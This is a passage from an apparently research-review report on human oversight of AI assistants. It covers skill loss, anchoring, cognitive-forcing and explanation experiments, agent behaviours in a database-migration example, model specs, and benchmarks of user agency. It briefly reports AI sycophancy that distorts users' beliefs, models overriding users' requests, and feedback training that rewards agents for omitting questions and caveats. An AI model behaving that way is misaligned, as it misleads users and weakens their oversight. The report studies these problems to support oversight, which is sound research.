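In programming courses, students who learned with AI did about as well in exams as those who learned without it. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 results from 10 studies and found a difference in exam scores of 0.14 standard deviations in favour of AI, which could be due to chance. The difference depended heavily on whether students could use AI in the exam. Those who had learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than the others when they could use it and 0.06 lower when they couldn't.

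The larger figure mostly measures how much AI helps during an exam. The smaller one is a better measure of what students learned, and its confidence interval runs from −0.36 to 0.24. The loss in the Turkish school, about a fifth of a standard deviation, falls well within that range, so the meta-analysis is evidence against a large average loss but not a moderate one. The individual results also varied widely, and six of the ten studies were not full experiments. Courses where a teacher decides how students use AI may also have very different results from courses where students paste in the answers.

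### Which skills does a person need in order to judge AI work?

People have let many skills lapse without much harm. Few accountants add up long columns of figures by hand, and Maes was happy never to repair her own car. Whether a skill can safely lapse depends on what the person still has to do.

Shen and Tamkin consider three abilities important for programmers who check AI code: finding faults, following what a piece of code does, and understanding the ideas behind a library well enough to see whether the AI has used it properly. Remembering the exact form of a command matters less, because a web search or an AI can quickly correct a mistake. On this view, programmers could forget a good deal and still supervise, but they would still need to find faults, the ability in which people who learned Trio with AI fell furthest behind.

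In the Trio experiment, the people who learned to find faults in code were those who had to work without AI, probably because they had made more mistakes of their own. An experienced programmer has already made thousands and may be able to leave routine code to an assistant for a while without losing much skill. A beginner who does the same misses the practice that develops judgement. The patent lawyers' results fit this difference, as does the finding that advanced programmers caught more silent defects than beginners. But neither study shows how long an expert's judgement lasts without practice.

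In some jobs, doing the work and checking it take the same skill. For example, a doctor who can no longer find polyps alone can't catch the ones the software misses. A loan officer is in a better position, because she can forget how to calculate monthly repayments and still understand a letter confirming that an applicant has settled a debt. Writers can leave spelling to software, but they need to know their subject well enough to notice when the assistant has left out an argument.

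Bainbridge was concerned with people taking over from a machine, which usually takes more skill than judging its output. A person may see that a result is wrong but be unable to produce the right one. This matters less when the work can wait. If a lending model fails, the bank can postpone decisions for a day and call on a few employees who still assess applications by hand, so not every officer needs to keep that skill. A pilot has to fly the aircraft as soon as the autopilot fails, so every pilot needs to be able to fly without it.

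A skill may also be worth learning because other skills depend on it. Calculators can handle fractions, but Liu and colleagues argue that pupils who never master fractions won't be able to learn algebra. An adult who learned both and has since become slow at fractions has lost much less.

As AI improves, people will need fewer skills to check its work, because it will make fewer of the kinds of mistakes they now have to catch. Yao accepts that losing a routine skill looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but thinks this argument fails where AI is weak or absent. If errors become rare, the people who still have to catch them will also get less practice.

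Good AI output can hide a loss of skill for years. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance both with AI and without it. A hospital could ask its radiologists to read a set of old scans without the software every year and compare the results with those of earlier years. The set should include scans that the software gets wrong, because patients depend on the radiologist's own skill in those cases.

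## Do thinking first, explanations or added effort restore judgement?

People who know enough to catch an AI's mistake often miss it after seeing the AI's answer. For example, when Shi and colleagues' raters could see the AI's candidate answers, they did worse on the questions it got wrong. Designers have tried four remedies: having people answer first, explaining the advice, forcing people to stop and think, and showing them doubts or opposing arguments.

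A remedy restores judgement only if people also leave right answers alone, because anyone who distrusts all advice will correct more errors.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Having people answer first is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion they see. A radiologist who has already recorded "no fracture" will notice the conflict if the software reports a fracture, and will then have a reason to look again.

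Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the think-first approach with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The researchers included Eric Horvitz, who designed LookOut. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own.

Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment from the start reported a finding the AI had flagged 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who gave their own answer first. The researchers also compared accuracy on the findings where they expected experts to disagree least.

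| | AI shown from the start | Radiologist answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |

Answering first made the radiologists follow the AI a little less, whether it was right or wrong. If these figures are accurate, answering first helps overall only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6 per cent of all findings. With so few radiologists, the 4-point gain could also be due to chance.

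The experiment shows that a simple mark can strongly influence an expert. The AI gave a probability for every finding and added a red triangle at 60 per cent or more. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 48 per cent of the findings just above that threshold and only 20 per cent of those just below it, although the AI's probabilities were nearly the same. Among radiologists who gave their own answers before seeing the output, the figures were 40 and 25 per cent. The triangle had the most influence on findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

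The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5 per cent of those that differed from the AI's. They may have been less anchored to the AI only because they were anchored to their own first answers. Answering first added little or no time, since both groups spent about 190 seconds on each X-ray on average.

A trial with a language model also found no overall advantage in answering first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnosis with the doctor's and comment on both. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent. Those who gave their own first scored 75 per cent before consulting the AI and 82 per cent afterwards. The difference between the groups' overall scores could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first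 scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The AI averaged 87 per cent alone, so doctors generally gained by following it on these cases. The trial doesn't report how often doctors accepted wrong advice, so their correction rate is unknown. After seeing the advice, doctors who had answered first scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

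Everett and colleagues also found that the doctor's answers could anchor the AI. They had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering those answers. Yet its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it was given them, and in 3 per cent when it wasn't. An AI that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is less useful for catching the doctor's mistakes. A hospital could avoid this by recording the doctor's answer without showing it to the model.

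The more accurate the model, the more of the problem comes from people ignoring good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors with advice from GPT-5 included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 per cent of difficult kidney cases, compared with 37.2 per cent for doctors without it and 77.1 per cent for GPT-5 alone. Doctors who were right at first rarely became wrong after seeing the advice. A procedure that made them hold on to their first answers more firmly would therefore have prevented few errors and could have led them to reject more good advice.

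### Explaining the advice

An explanation is supposed to let people judge the AI's reasons as well as its answer. If a lending system recommends refusal and shows an unpaid debt as the reason, an officer who knows the applicant has paid it can reject the recommendation.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). They chose items on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate, so that each might correct the other's errors. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

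On the beer reviews, people scored 89 per cent when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when an expert had written them. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong.

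Book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were easier to see on these reviews, so people learned to rely on it less. But on the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations persuaded people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers.

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their explanations increased people's reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. Inconsistencies within an explanation could also make people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

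People can check a source or spot a contradiction without redoing the whole task, which may be why these features helped. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to, and an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time suggested one. For some participants, the AI also highlighted the path it had taken, which went through a wall when its answer was wrong.

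On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced over-reliance and raised overall accuracy, so people weren't simply rejecting more advice. Following a highlighted line through a large maze is much easier than solving the maze. When the AI wrote out its route as "left, up, right" and so on, the benefit disappeared because people had to trace every step themselves.

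In a further test, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore see over-reliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right.

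Every wrong explanation in their mazes contained a visible mistake, an advantage that most real tasks lack. In lending, the closest equivalent to a highlighted path would be a link to the debt record, which the officer could compare with the letter confirming payment. A paragraph about the applicant's "weak credit history" would be more like the written directions, because checking it could take as long as assessing the application.

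### Forcing people to stop and think

Even a good explanation won't help someone who doesn't read it. Cognitive forcing is meant to solve this by making people think before they can see or accept advice. They may have to answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared these designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

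The table shows how often people found the right ingredient. The figures in the middle row, for questions the AI got right, are approximate because they are inferred from the published averages, which don't report those questions separately.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | About 40% | About 72% | About 67% |
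| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing raised the correction rate from 8 to 27 per cent, but people still did much worse on these questions than those who had no AI. Lost right answers on other questions largely offset the gain, so overall accuracy was nearly the same with and without forcing. None of the three forcing designs was significantly better than the others.

Buçinca and colleagues found that the benefit also depended on need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys demanding thinking. Forcing helped both high and low scorers find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But the full task also required choosing the best substitute, and only high scorers improved significantly on it, from 2 to 11 per cent. Low scorers went from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. A design meant to protect people from bad advice may therefore be least helpful to those who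 don't tend to question it.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ones that showed advice immediately. They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, though neither difference was statistically significant. Across the designs, people who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. A company that chose a design by user preference could easily pick one that led users to accept more errors.

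Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 participants. The designs were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition.

Cognitive forcing has also had mixed results when people review the plans that language models write before starting a task. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind each step, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

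People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, but their advantage was statistically significant only over the "what if" group, not over people who had no questions to answer. But when Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than answering no questions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that questions about a plan help people judge it. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although they did worse with them.

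None of these experiments shows whether forcing still works after months of daily use. Permission prompts also make people stop before they accept an action, and many learn to click through them. People could similarly learn to spend a 30-second wait checking email.

### Showing doubt

Another approach is to tell people where the AI is likely to be wrong, so they can focus their checking there. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, so a simple method is to highlight the pieces with low probability. But these probabilities measure how predictable the text is, not whether it is correct. A variable name in a program, for example, may be hard to predict and still be a good choice.

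*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compared this method with highlighting the parts of a code suggestion that a separate model predicted a programmer would later edit. In an experiment with 30 programmers, participants finished faster and made more targeted edits with the second method. These results show a gain in efficiency, but not whether participants corrected more of the errors. Highlighting could even make errors elsewhere harder to notice, as happened when breast-screening readers looked less carefully at areas the AI hadn't marked.

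Highlighting uncertain words in AI advice mainly made ordinary users more cautious when they answered difficult questions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people LSAT questions and asked them to estimate the number of beans in a jar. Everyone answered alone first, then received advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Besides plain advice, the researchers tested advice with uncertain words highlighted, advice with a reminder to verify the information, and advice that argued for an answer without stating it.

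Highlighting and unstated answers made people better at keeping their own answer when the LSAT advice was wrong. People also tended to follow good advice less, though that decrease wasn't statistically significant. Only the reminder improved the balance between the two, and it didn't do so for the jar estimates. Each person answered just two questions of each kind, so the reminder was still new. People might stop noticing it if it appeared under every reply.

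The experiment also shows that answering first doesn't guarantee good use of advice. Participants got 36 per cent of the LSAT questions right alone and 46 per cent after seeing advice that was right half the time. They would have reached 62 per cent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice. In some conditions, people gained more confidence after making the wrong choice about the advice than after making the right one.

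### Arguments for more than one answer

A warning gives people a reason to doubt an answer but no alternative to consider. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tried to supply an alternative by showing people the best argument for each answer. They asked 192 people four questions each about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on three of the four. Everyone could question the model, but half first read its arguments for both answers.

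People who had read both arguments answered 73 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 69 per cent for the others. The gain wasn't statistically significant, and the model alone scored 75 per cent. On questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others, though the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

This result is more promising than a simple rise in rejections, because overall accuracy didn't fall. But people who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general, and there was no clear evidence that they distinguished better between its right and wrong answers. Their stated probabilities were also less accurate. Reading a good case for each side seems to have weakened their trust in the model without giving them a reliable way to choose. Recchia and colleagues used older OpenAI models, and a newer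 one might produce more persuasive arguments for both the wrong answer and the right one.

Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar, explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI had low confidence in its first. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. To correct an error, a person has to suspect the AI's answer and also find a better one.

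In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposes that systems leave out the recommendation and instead give evidence for and against the options a person is considering. He calls this evaluative AI. A loan officer could ask what supports approving an application and what counts against it, and the system might list a steady income on one side and a recorded debt on the other. Without a recommendation to confirm, she would have to weigh the evidence herself.

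In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Miller's proposal. People who used it made more accurate decisions than those who received a recommendation and relied less on the AI, though they ignored it slightly more often when it would have helped. They also did better than people who saw only an explanation. Their higher overall accuracy suggests that they were using the evidence and not just rejecting advice, but an independent replication would be useful because Miller helped to test his own proposal.

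Evidence without a verdict can still steer people. If the system omits the letter about the settled debt, the officer will weigh an incomplete list, like a writer whose assistant suggests arguments for only one side. The method also takes effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer a simple recommendation, and describes the approach as best suited to important decisions where experts have time to explore the options. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better when an organisation must make many decisions.

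### When is the extra effort worth it?

All these remedies can help only when the AI is wrong, but the person usually makes the extra effort in every case. The same remedy can therefore be worthwhile with one system and harmful with another.

Suppose, as Buçinca and colleagues' results imply, that cognitive forcing raises the share of the AI's errors that people correct by 19 percentage points, but also leads them to answer wrongly in 5 per cent of the cases that the AI got right. Each case involves a 30-second wait. The table compares an AI that is wrong in a quarter of cases, as theirs was, with one that is wrong in 2 per cent.

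| Per 1,000 cases | AI wrong in 250 | AI wrong in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra errors corrected | 48 | 4 |
| Extra right answers lost | 38 | 49 |
| Change in right answers | 10 more | 45 fewer |
| Extra waiting time | 8.3 hours | 8.3 hours |

With these figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about one case in five. The 5 per cent loss is a rough estimate, and experts might lose fewer right answers. But even if nobody lost any, people would wait about 10 minutes for each extra correction with the less accurate AI and more than two hours with the more accurate one.

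Two hours is worth spending on a correction that prevents a death, but not on one that fixes a typing mistake. With the better AI, and ignoring the waiting time, forcing would still reduce total harm if each error it corrected did more than about 13 times as much damage as each right answer it lost. Missing a cancer might well be that much worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan, but approving the wrong applicant for a routine loan seems unlikely to be 13 times worse than refusing the right one.

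The person making the effort may also gain less from it than the organisation does. A loan officer paid for each file she closes may treat the 30 seconds before the recommendation appears as a delay, then confirm the recommendation as soon as she sees it.

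## Which assistant behaviours would keep the person in charge?

Cognitive forcing slows people down in every case, whereas an assistant built on a language model can ask about the one choice that matters and do the routine work without comment. How much the person decides therefore depends on how the model behaves as well as on the design of the interface.

### Moving a customer table

Suppose an online shop keeps its customers in one database table with 48,000 rows. Each row holds a name, an email address, a postal address and a record of whether the customer has agreed to marketing emails. A programmer asks an AI agent to move the data to a new layout that gives postal addresses their own table, so someone with two addresses needs only one customer record. Six hundred email addresses appear twice in the old table. If each of these belongs to one person, the new layout should have 47,400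 customers and 48,000 addresses.

The table shows what the agent might say or do for each of nine behaviours. The last column separates behaviours that have improved people's decisions in experiments from those that people merely like and those supported only by argument.

| Behaviour | In the migration, the agent... | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about choices that depend on the user's values | "For 90 customers, one row agrees to marketing and the other refuses. Should I record a refusal, or leave it blank until you have asked them?" | An interruption, and a delay if she is away | Argued for |
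| State assumptions | "I treated two rows with the same email address as one person." | More to read | Argued for; related tests are discouraging |
| Offer real alternatives | "We can switch tonight and close the shop for an hour, or run both tables for two weeks." | Time to compare them | Mixed effects on decisions |
| Let the user set the level of help | Follows her rule to choose column types itself but ask before changing any consent record | Rules take time to write and can miss cases | Liked; one test found no better decisions |
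| Return work in units that she can check | Moves 200 customers first and shows ten of them before and after | Repeated stops | Liked; indirect support for better checking |
| Pause before irreversible steps | Asks before deleting the old table | Delay, and fatigue if it happens often | People stop some harmful actions |
| Name what it did not verify | "The row counts match. I haven't run the monthly billing report, which reads the old table." | Extra work for her | Indirect support |
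| Mark which parts it wrote | Records that it wrote the merging code and she wrote the consent rule | Clutter | Requested by users in a small study |
| Give hints when the user wants to learn | "What happens to an order if its customer has two rows?" | Slower work | Protected learning in one large experiment |

### What the behaviours are for, and how well they work

Giving hints has the best evidence, but that evidence is about learning rather than the decision at hand. Hints are meant to help the programmer learn enough to plan or check the next migration herself. In Bastani and colleagues' school experiment, pupils whose tutor gave hints avoided the drop in exam scores seen among pupils who used ordinary chat. But hints would only delay a programmer who knows databases well and has to finish by midnight.

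A pause before an irreversible step gives her a last chance to prevent harm. The permission experiments by Anthropic and Yan showed that people take that chance only some of the time. The agent can often rely less on the pause by making the step reversible. If it renames the old table and keeps it for 30 days, she can restore the data when something breaks, even if she approved the change without thinking. The shop then holds two copies of its customers' details for a month, which adds a privacy risk.

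Dividing the work into units she can check lets her judge it while a mistake is still small. People like confirming an agent's work at intermediate points, and Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study suggests that they accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easy. The choice of unit matters, though, because the counts of 47,400 and 48,000 would come out right even if the agent had attached every address to the wrong customer. Showing her ten customers before and after the move, including some merged ones, would make that mistake obvious.

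When an agent lists what it hasn't verified, the person knows which check to do next. This addresses the most common failure in *Looks Fine to Me*, where programmers ran checks that couldn't have revealed the defect. But the person may treat everything left off the list as safe, as breast-screening readers did with unmarked areas. The list is also useful only if it is true, so the person should be able to open the record of what the agent ran.

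Alternatives are meant to let her choose a course instead of accepting or rejecting a single proposal. Le, Miller and colleagues found that people decided better with evidence for and against several options than with a recommendation. In Shi and colleagues' study, however, raters corrected fewer errors when they saw three candidate answers. The results may differ because a plausible wrong answer can mislead someone. Her two options, an hour's closure and two weeks of double running, are both workable, so the choice depends on the shop's priorities. A second option that no sensible person would pick would give her no extra control.

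Asking the person about values helps meet the tracking condition, under which the result should respond to the relevant human reasons. The database can't settle whether the shop should contact those 90 customers. The case for asking is strong, but it rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence, because AuthorizationBench measured the agents' conduct and didn't test how well people answer.

If the agent states its assumptions, she can supply facts it lacks. For instance, she may know that many couples share an email address, and that the agent has therefore merged different people. The related experiments are not encouraging. Looking for assumptions did not clearly help the participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study, and the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study were poor at spotting incorrect assertions. But those participants had less of this kind of knowledge than someone who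 works at the shop, so seeing the agent's assumptions might help her more.

The last two behaviours are marking authorship and letting people set the level of help. With authorship marked, someone who finds a wrong consent record next year can see whether the agent or the programmer wrote the rule behind it. Settings for the level of help accommodate differences between people, but they don't guarantee good decisions, as Yan's experiment with self-written permission rules showed.

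### Seeing what the agent is working from

A user can also control what information an assistant takes into account. Suppose the programmer had earlier discussed deleting customers who hadn't bought anything for five years, then dropped the idea. That exchange may still be in the agent's context (the material it draws on for its next step) and could affect the migration.

Li and colleagues tested their prototype, Contextify, with six people, who each did one 15-minute product-design task in it and another in ChatGPT. Contextify displays the conversation as a map where users can exclude a message or move a side discussion onto its own branch. Participants' sense of control came more from seeing what was in the context than from being able to change it. One said he could finally tell "which information is inside the context window and which is not".

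Participants also thought that accepting or rejecting the AI's suggestions was too crude a choice. One wanted to save a suggestion on another branch and come back to it. Another feared that an overactive assistant would leave him clicking "accept" with an "empty head". Participants welcomed suggestions while exploring ideas, but less so once they had settled on a direction, and one said that constant suggestions would be disruptive. In the migration, the agent might therefore offer alternatives before the programmer chooses a plan and stop offering them afterwards.

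Six people's impressions can't show that a visible context improves decisions. Users can see what the model received, but not which parts influenced its answer.

### When good behaviours get in each other's way

Each behaviour seems to take little effort to deal with on its own, but they all take up the same person's attention. If the new layout has 40 columns and the agent asks about every one, the programmer may be approving without reading by the time the agent reaches the consent records. The programmer could just as easily miss the important assumption in a list of 30.

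Very small units can hide errors that involve more than one change. The merged customers and the moved orders may each look right, yet some orders may point to customer records that the merge removed. She can see that only if the agent presents the two changes together. The level-of-help setting can also conflict with the pause, since a user who is tired of prompts can switch them off, including the one before the deletion.

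The agent therefore has to rank its questions by how much harm a wrong choice could do and how hard that choice would be to undo. It might ask about the 90 consent records, state the assumption that affects 600 email addresses, and choose the column types without comment. People disagree about which choices belong in each group, and models in DelegationBench followed written rules well, so a short rule from the programmer is probably safer than letting the agent guess what she cares about.

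### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version is built around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

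Several of the nine behaviours entered the Spec before that. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two principles for agents from September 2025. An agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user, and it should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. In the version of the Spec published that October, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to identify which actions depend on guesses about the user's goals, and to ask questions where appropriate. In August 2026 the company added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

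OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, also says that agents should fill in missing details themselves while controlling side effects. An agent could use that expectation to justify choosing the column types, but also to justify settling the consent question without asking.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the October 2026 version moved the principle on side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to a level that users can override. The programmer could therefore tell the agent to delete the old table without further notice. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it is consistent with letting users choose what to delegate. Under a new root-level rule, the model should also treat side effects as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. For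 example, the agent should treat the deletion as real even if the database appears to be a test copy.

The new guidance on context is harder to reconcile with stating assumptions. Mowshowitz describes it as telling the model to use what it knows about a user "silently or naturally" where possible. This makes conversation smoother, but if the agent remembers that the programmer usually prefers quick switches and plans one without mentioning the memory, she won't know to tell it that this case is different.

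Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more emphasis on character and virtue, whereas Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action. Outsiders can test a rule such as "disclose irreversible actions" fairly easily. A model with good judgement might notice the conflicting consent records even though no rule mentions them, but its developer would find that judgement harder to demonstrate. Both documents state what the companies intend, so evidence about conduct has to come from elsewhere.

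### How models measure up

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 models on six behaviours that they regard as supporting human agency. Three overlap with the migration: asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and encouraging learning. The others are correcting misinformation, respecting the user's values and keeping social boundaries, for instance by declining to act as someone's romantic partner. One language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another marked the replies, starting from ten points and deducting for each fault.

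| Behaviour | Average score | What a typical reply did |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | 24% | Answered without asking |
| Encourage learning | 34% | Explained the steps, then gave the answer that the user had asked it to hold back |
| Defer important decisions | 39% | Expressed hesitation, then recommended a course of action |

The averages don't show how quickly models have changed. Twelve older models scored under 10 per cent on clarifying questions, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62 and 81 per cent. The newest models tested are from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the models in use now.

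Improvement on one behaviour didn't carry over to the rest. Claude models did best overall but worst at respecting users' values. That test gave users odd preferences, such as a fondness for palindromes, to weigh against ordinary benefits such as money. Some Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored only 12 to 24 per cent. Grok did well on the behaviours closest to following instructions and badly on the two that most require resisting a user's request. "Supporting agency" evidently covers behaviours that can conflict, so a single total score would mean little.

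The AI judge's marks were closer to the human raters' average than a typical rater's marks were. But the scores only measure how models behave, and don't show how that behaviour affects the people who use them. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomised trials to measure those effects, and they warn developers against treating the scores as a target. Each test was also a single message, so none covered an agent halfway through a long task.

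### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They count users as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A person's real values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and over 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's.

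Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could seriously distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 76,000 a day assuming 100 million daily conversations. In these cases, Claude usually agreed too readily with what the user already believed. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a partner and appeared to send Claude's words unchanged. A few came back with regrets such as "it wasn't me".

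Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of conversations, and under 1 per cent of those showed moderate or severe potential. This low figure doesn't show that programmers keep control of their code, because the researchers first filtered out purely technical uses and their scale treats help with technical tasks as harmless to the user's agency. If the programmer let an agent merge the wrong customers, the study would probably not have counted it. The figure concerns personal values and beliefs, so it doesn't measure whether people catch mistakes, which is the subject of the evidence on silent defects.

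### Why immediate approval is a poor guide

Developers have long trained assistants partly on human feedback. People compare or rate replies, a second model (the preference model) learns to predict their judgements, and the assistant learns to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Most of this feedback records what people think when they give it.

Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. People can mark down a reply once they notice harm, but many have left the conversation by then.

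The same could happen with the migration. Suppose one agent finishes in ten minutes and reports success, while another asks about consent, shows ten sample customers and mentions that it hasn't run the billing report. The programmer may well rate the first agent higher, and if the billing report fails at the end of the month, nobody will change the rating. Training on such ratings would reward agents for leaving out questions and caveats.

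How far this happens in practice is uncertain. Users chose whether to give ratings, and they rated whole conversations without seeing an alternative. When Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, choosing its highest-scored replies did not clearly change the share that were disempowering. The preference model was less biased than raw thumbs-up ratings, but it offered little protection against disempowering replies.

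*CollabLLM* (2025) describes a different reward, which scores a reply by its effect on the rest of the conversation. The training method estimates this effect by simulating how the conversation could continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users rate a finished migration 0.9 and a question about consent 0.5. A reward based on each reply alone would favour finishing the migration. But if half of all users wanted a different consent rule and have to ask for repairs, their conversations might end at 0.3, so the average score for finishing without asking would be 0.6. If conversations that begin with the question end at 0.8, asking is the better choice.

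Such a method can reward a useful question that mildly annoys the user at the time. But it helps only with consequences that show up within the simulated conversation, so it would miss a billing failure three weeks later or the gradual loss of the programmer's ability to plan a migration. If the simulated user is more patient than a real one, the model may also learn to ask too many questions.

### Is it paternalistic to hold back help?

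An assistant that gives a hint when someone asks for an answer overrides that person's choice, even if the hint is meant to help. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may know exactly what their request leaves open and still prefer a quick best guess to a clarifying question. The objection about overriding choices also applies to their benchmark, because a model loses marks for making a decision that the user explicitly asked it to make.

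OpenAI's answer is to inform people without deciding for them. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that an AI which replaces a person's value judgements with its own may disempower them, even if it means well. They make an exception for acute crises, when immediate safety comes first. They also don't regard every lost skill as a harm. For example, they wouldn't consider someone worse off for losing the ability to navigate by the stars if that person has GPS.

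People often can't see what they are losing, as with the Turkish pupils who used the ordinary chat. This is the best argument for some paternalism, but it is a better reason to tell people about the loss than to withhold answers. The agent could tell a trainee programmer that learners who take complete solutions tend to do worse on their own, offer her hints, and give her the script if she still wants it. Withholding answers is easier to justify in a school, because teachers already decide how pupils practise.

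The objection is also weaker when somebody else would bear the harm. Although the programmer can do without a lesson in database design, she can't withdraw 90 customers' refusals for them. A question about those records protects the customers, and her employer can reasonably insist on it even if she finds it annoying.

### Checking that someone understands the work

An employer could also require her to understand what she approves, which no behaviour of the agent can ensure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to test this at companies that develop advanced AI, where AI now writes most new code. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it in a meeting, much like an oral exam. Those people could use AI to find and display material but not to produce their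 answers. If none of them could explain an important aspect of the work, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until it had fixed the problem.

Auditors wouldn't need to examine every project. If a quarter of all projects would fail, auditing 17 chosen at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If one project in 20 would fail, they would need to audit 90 for the same chance. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which may not hold if one overworked team produces most of them.

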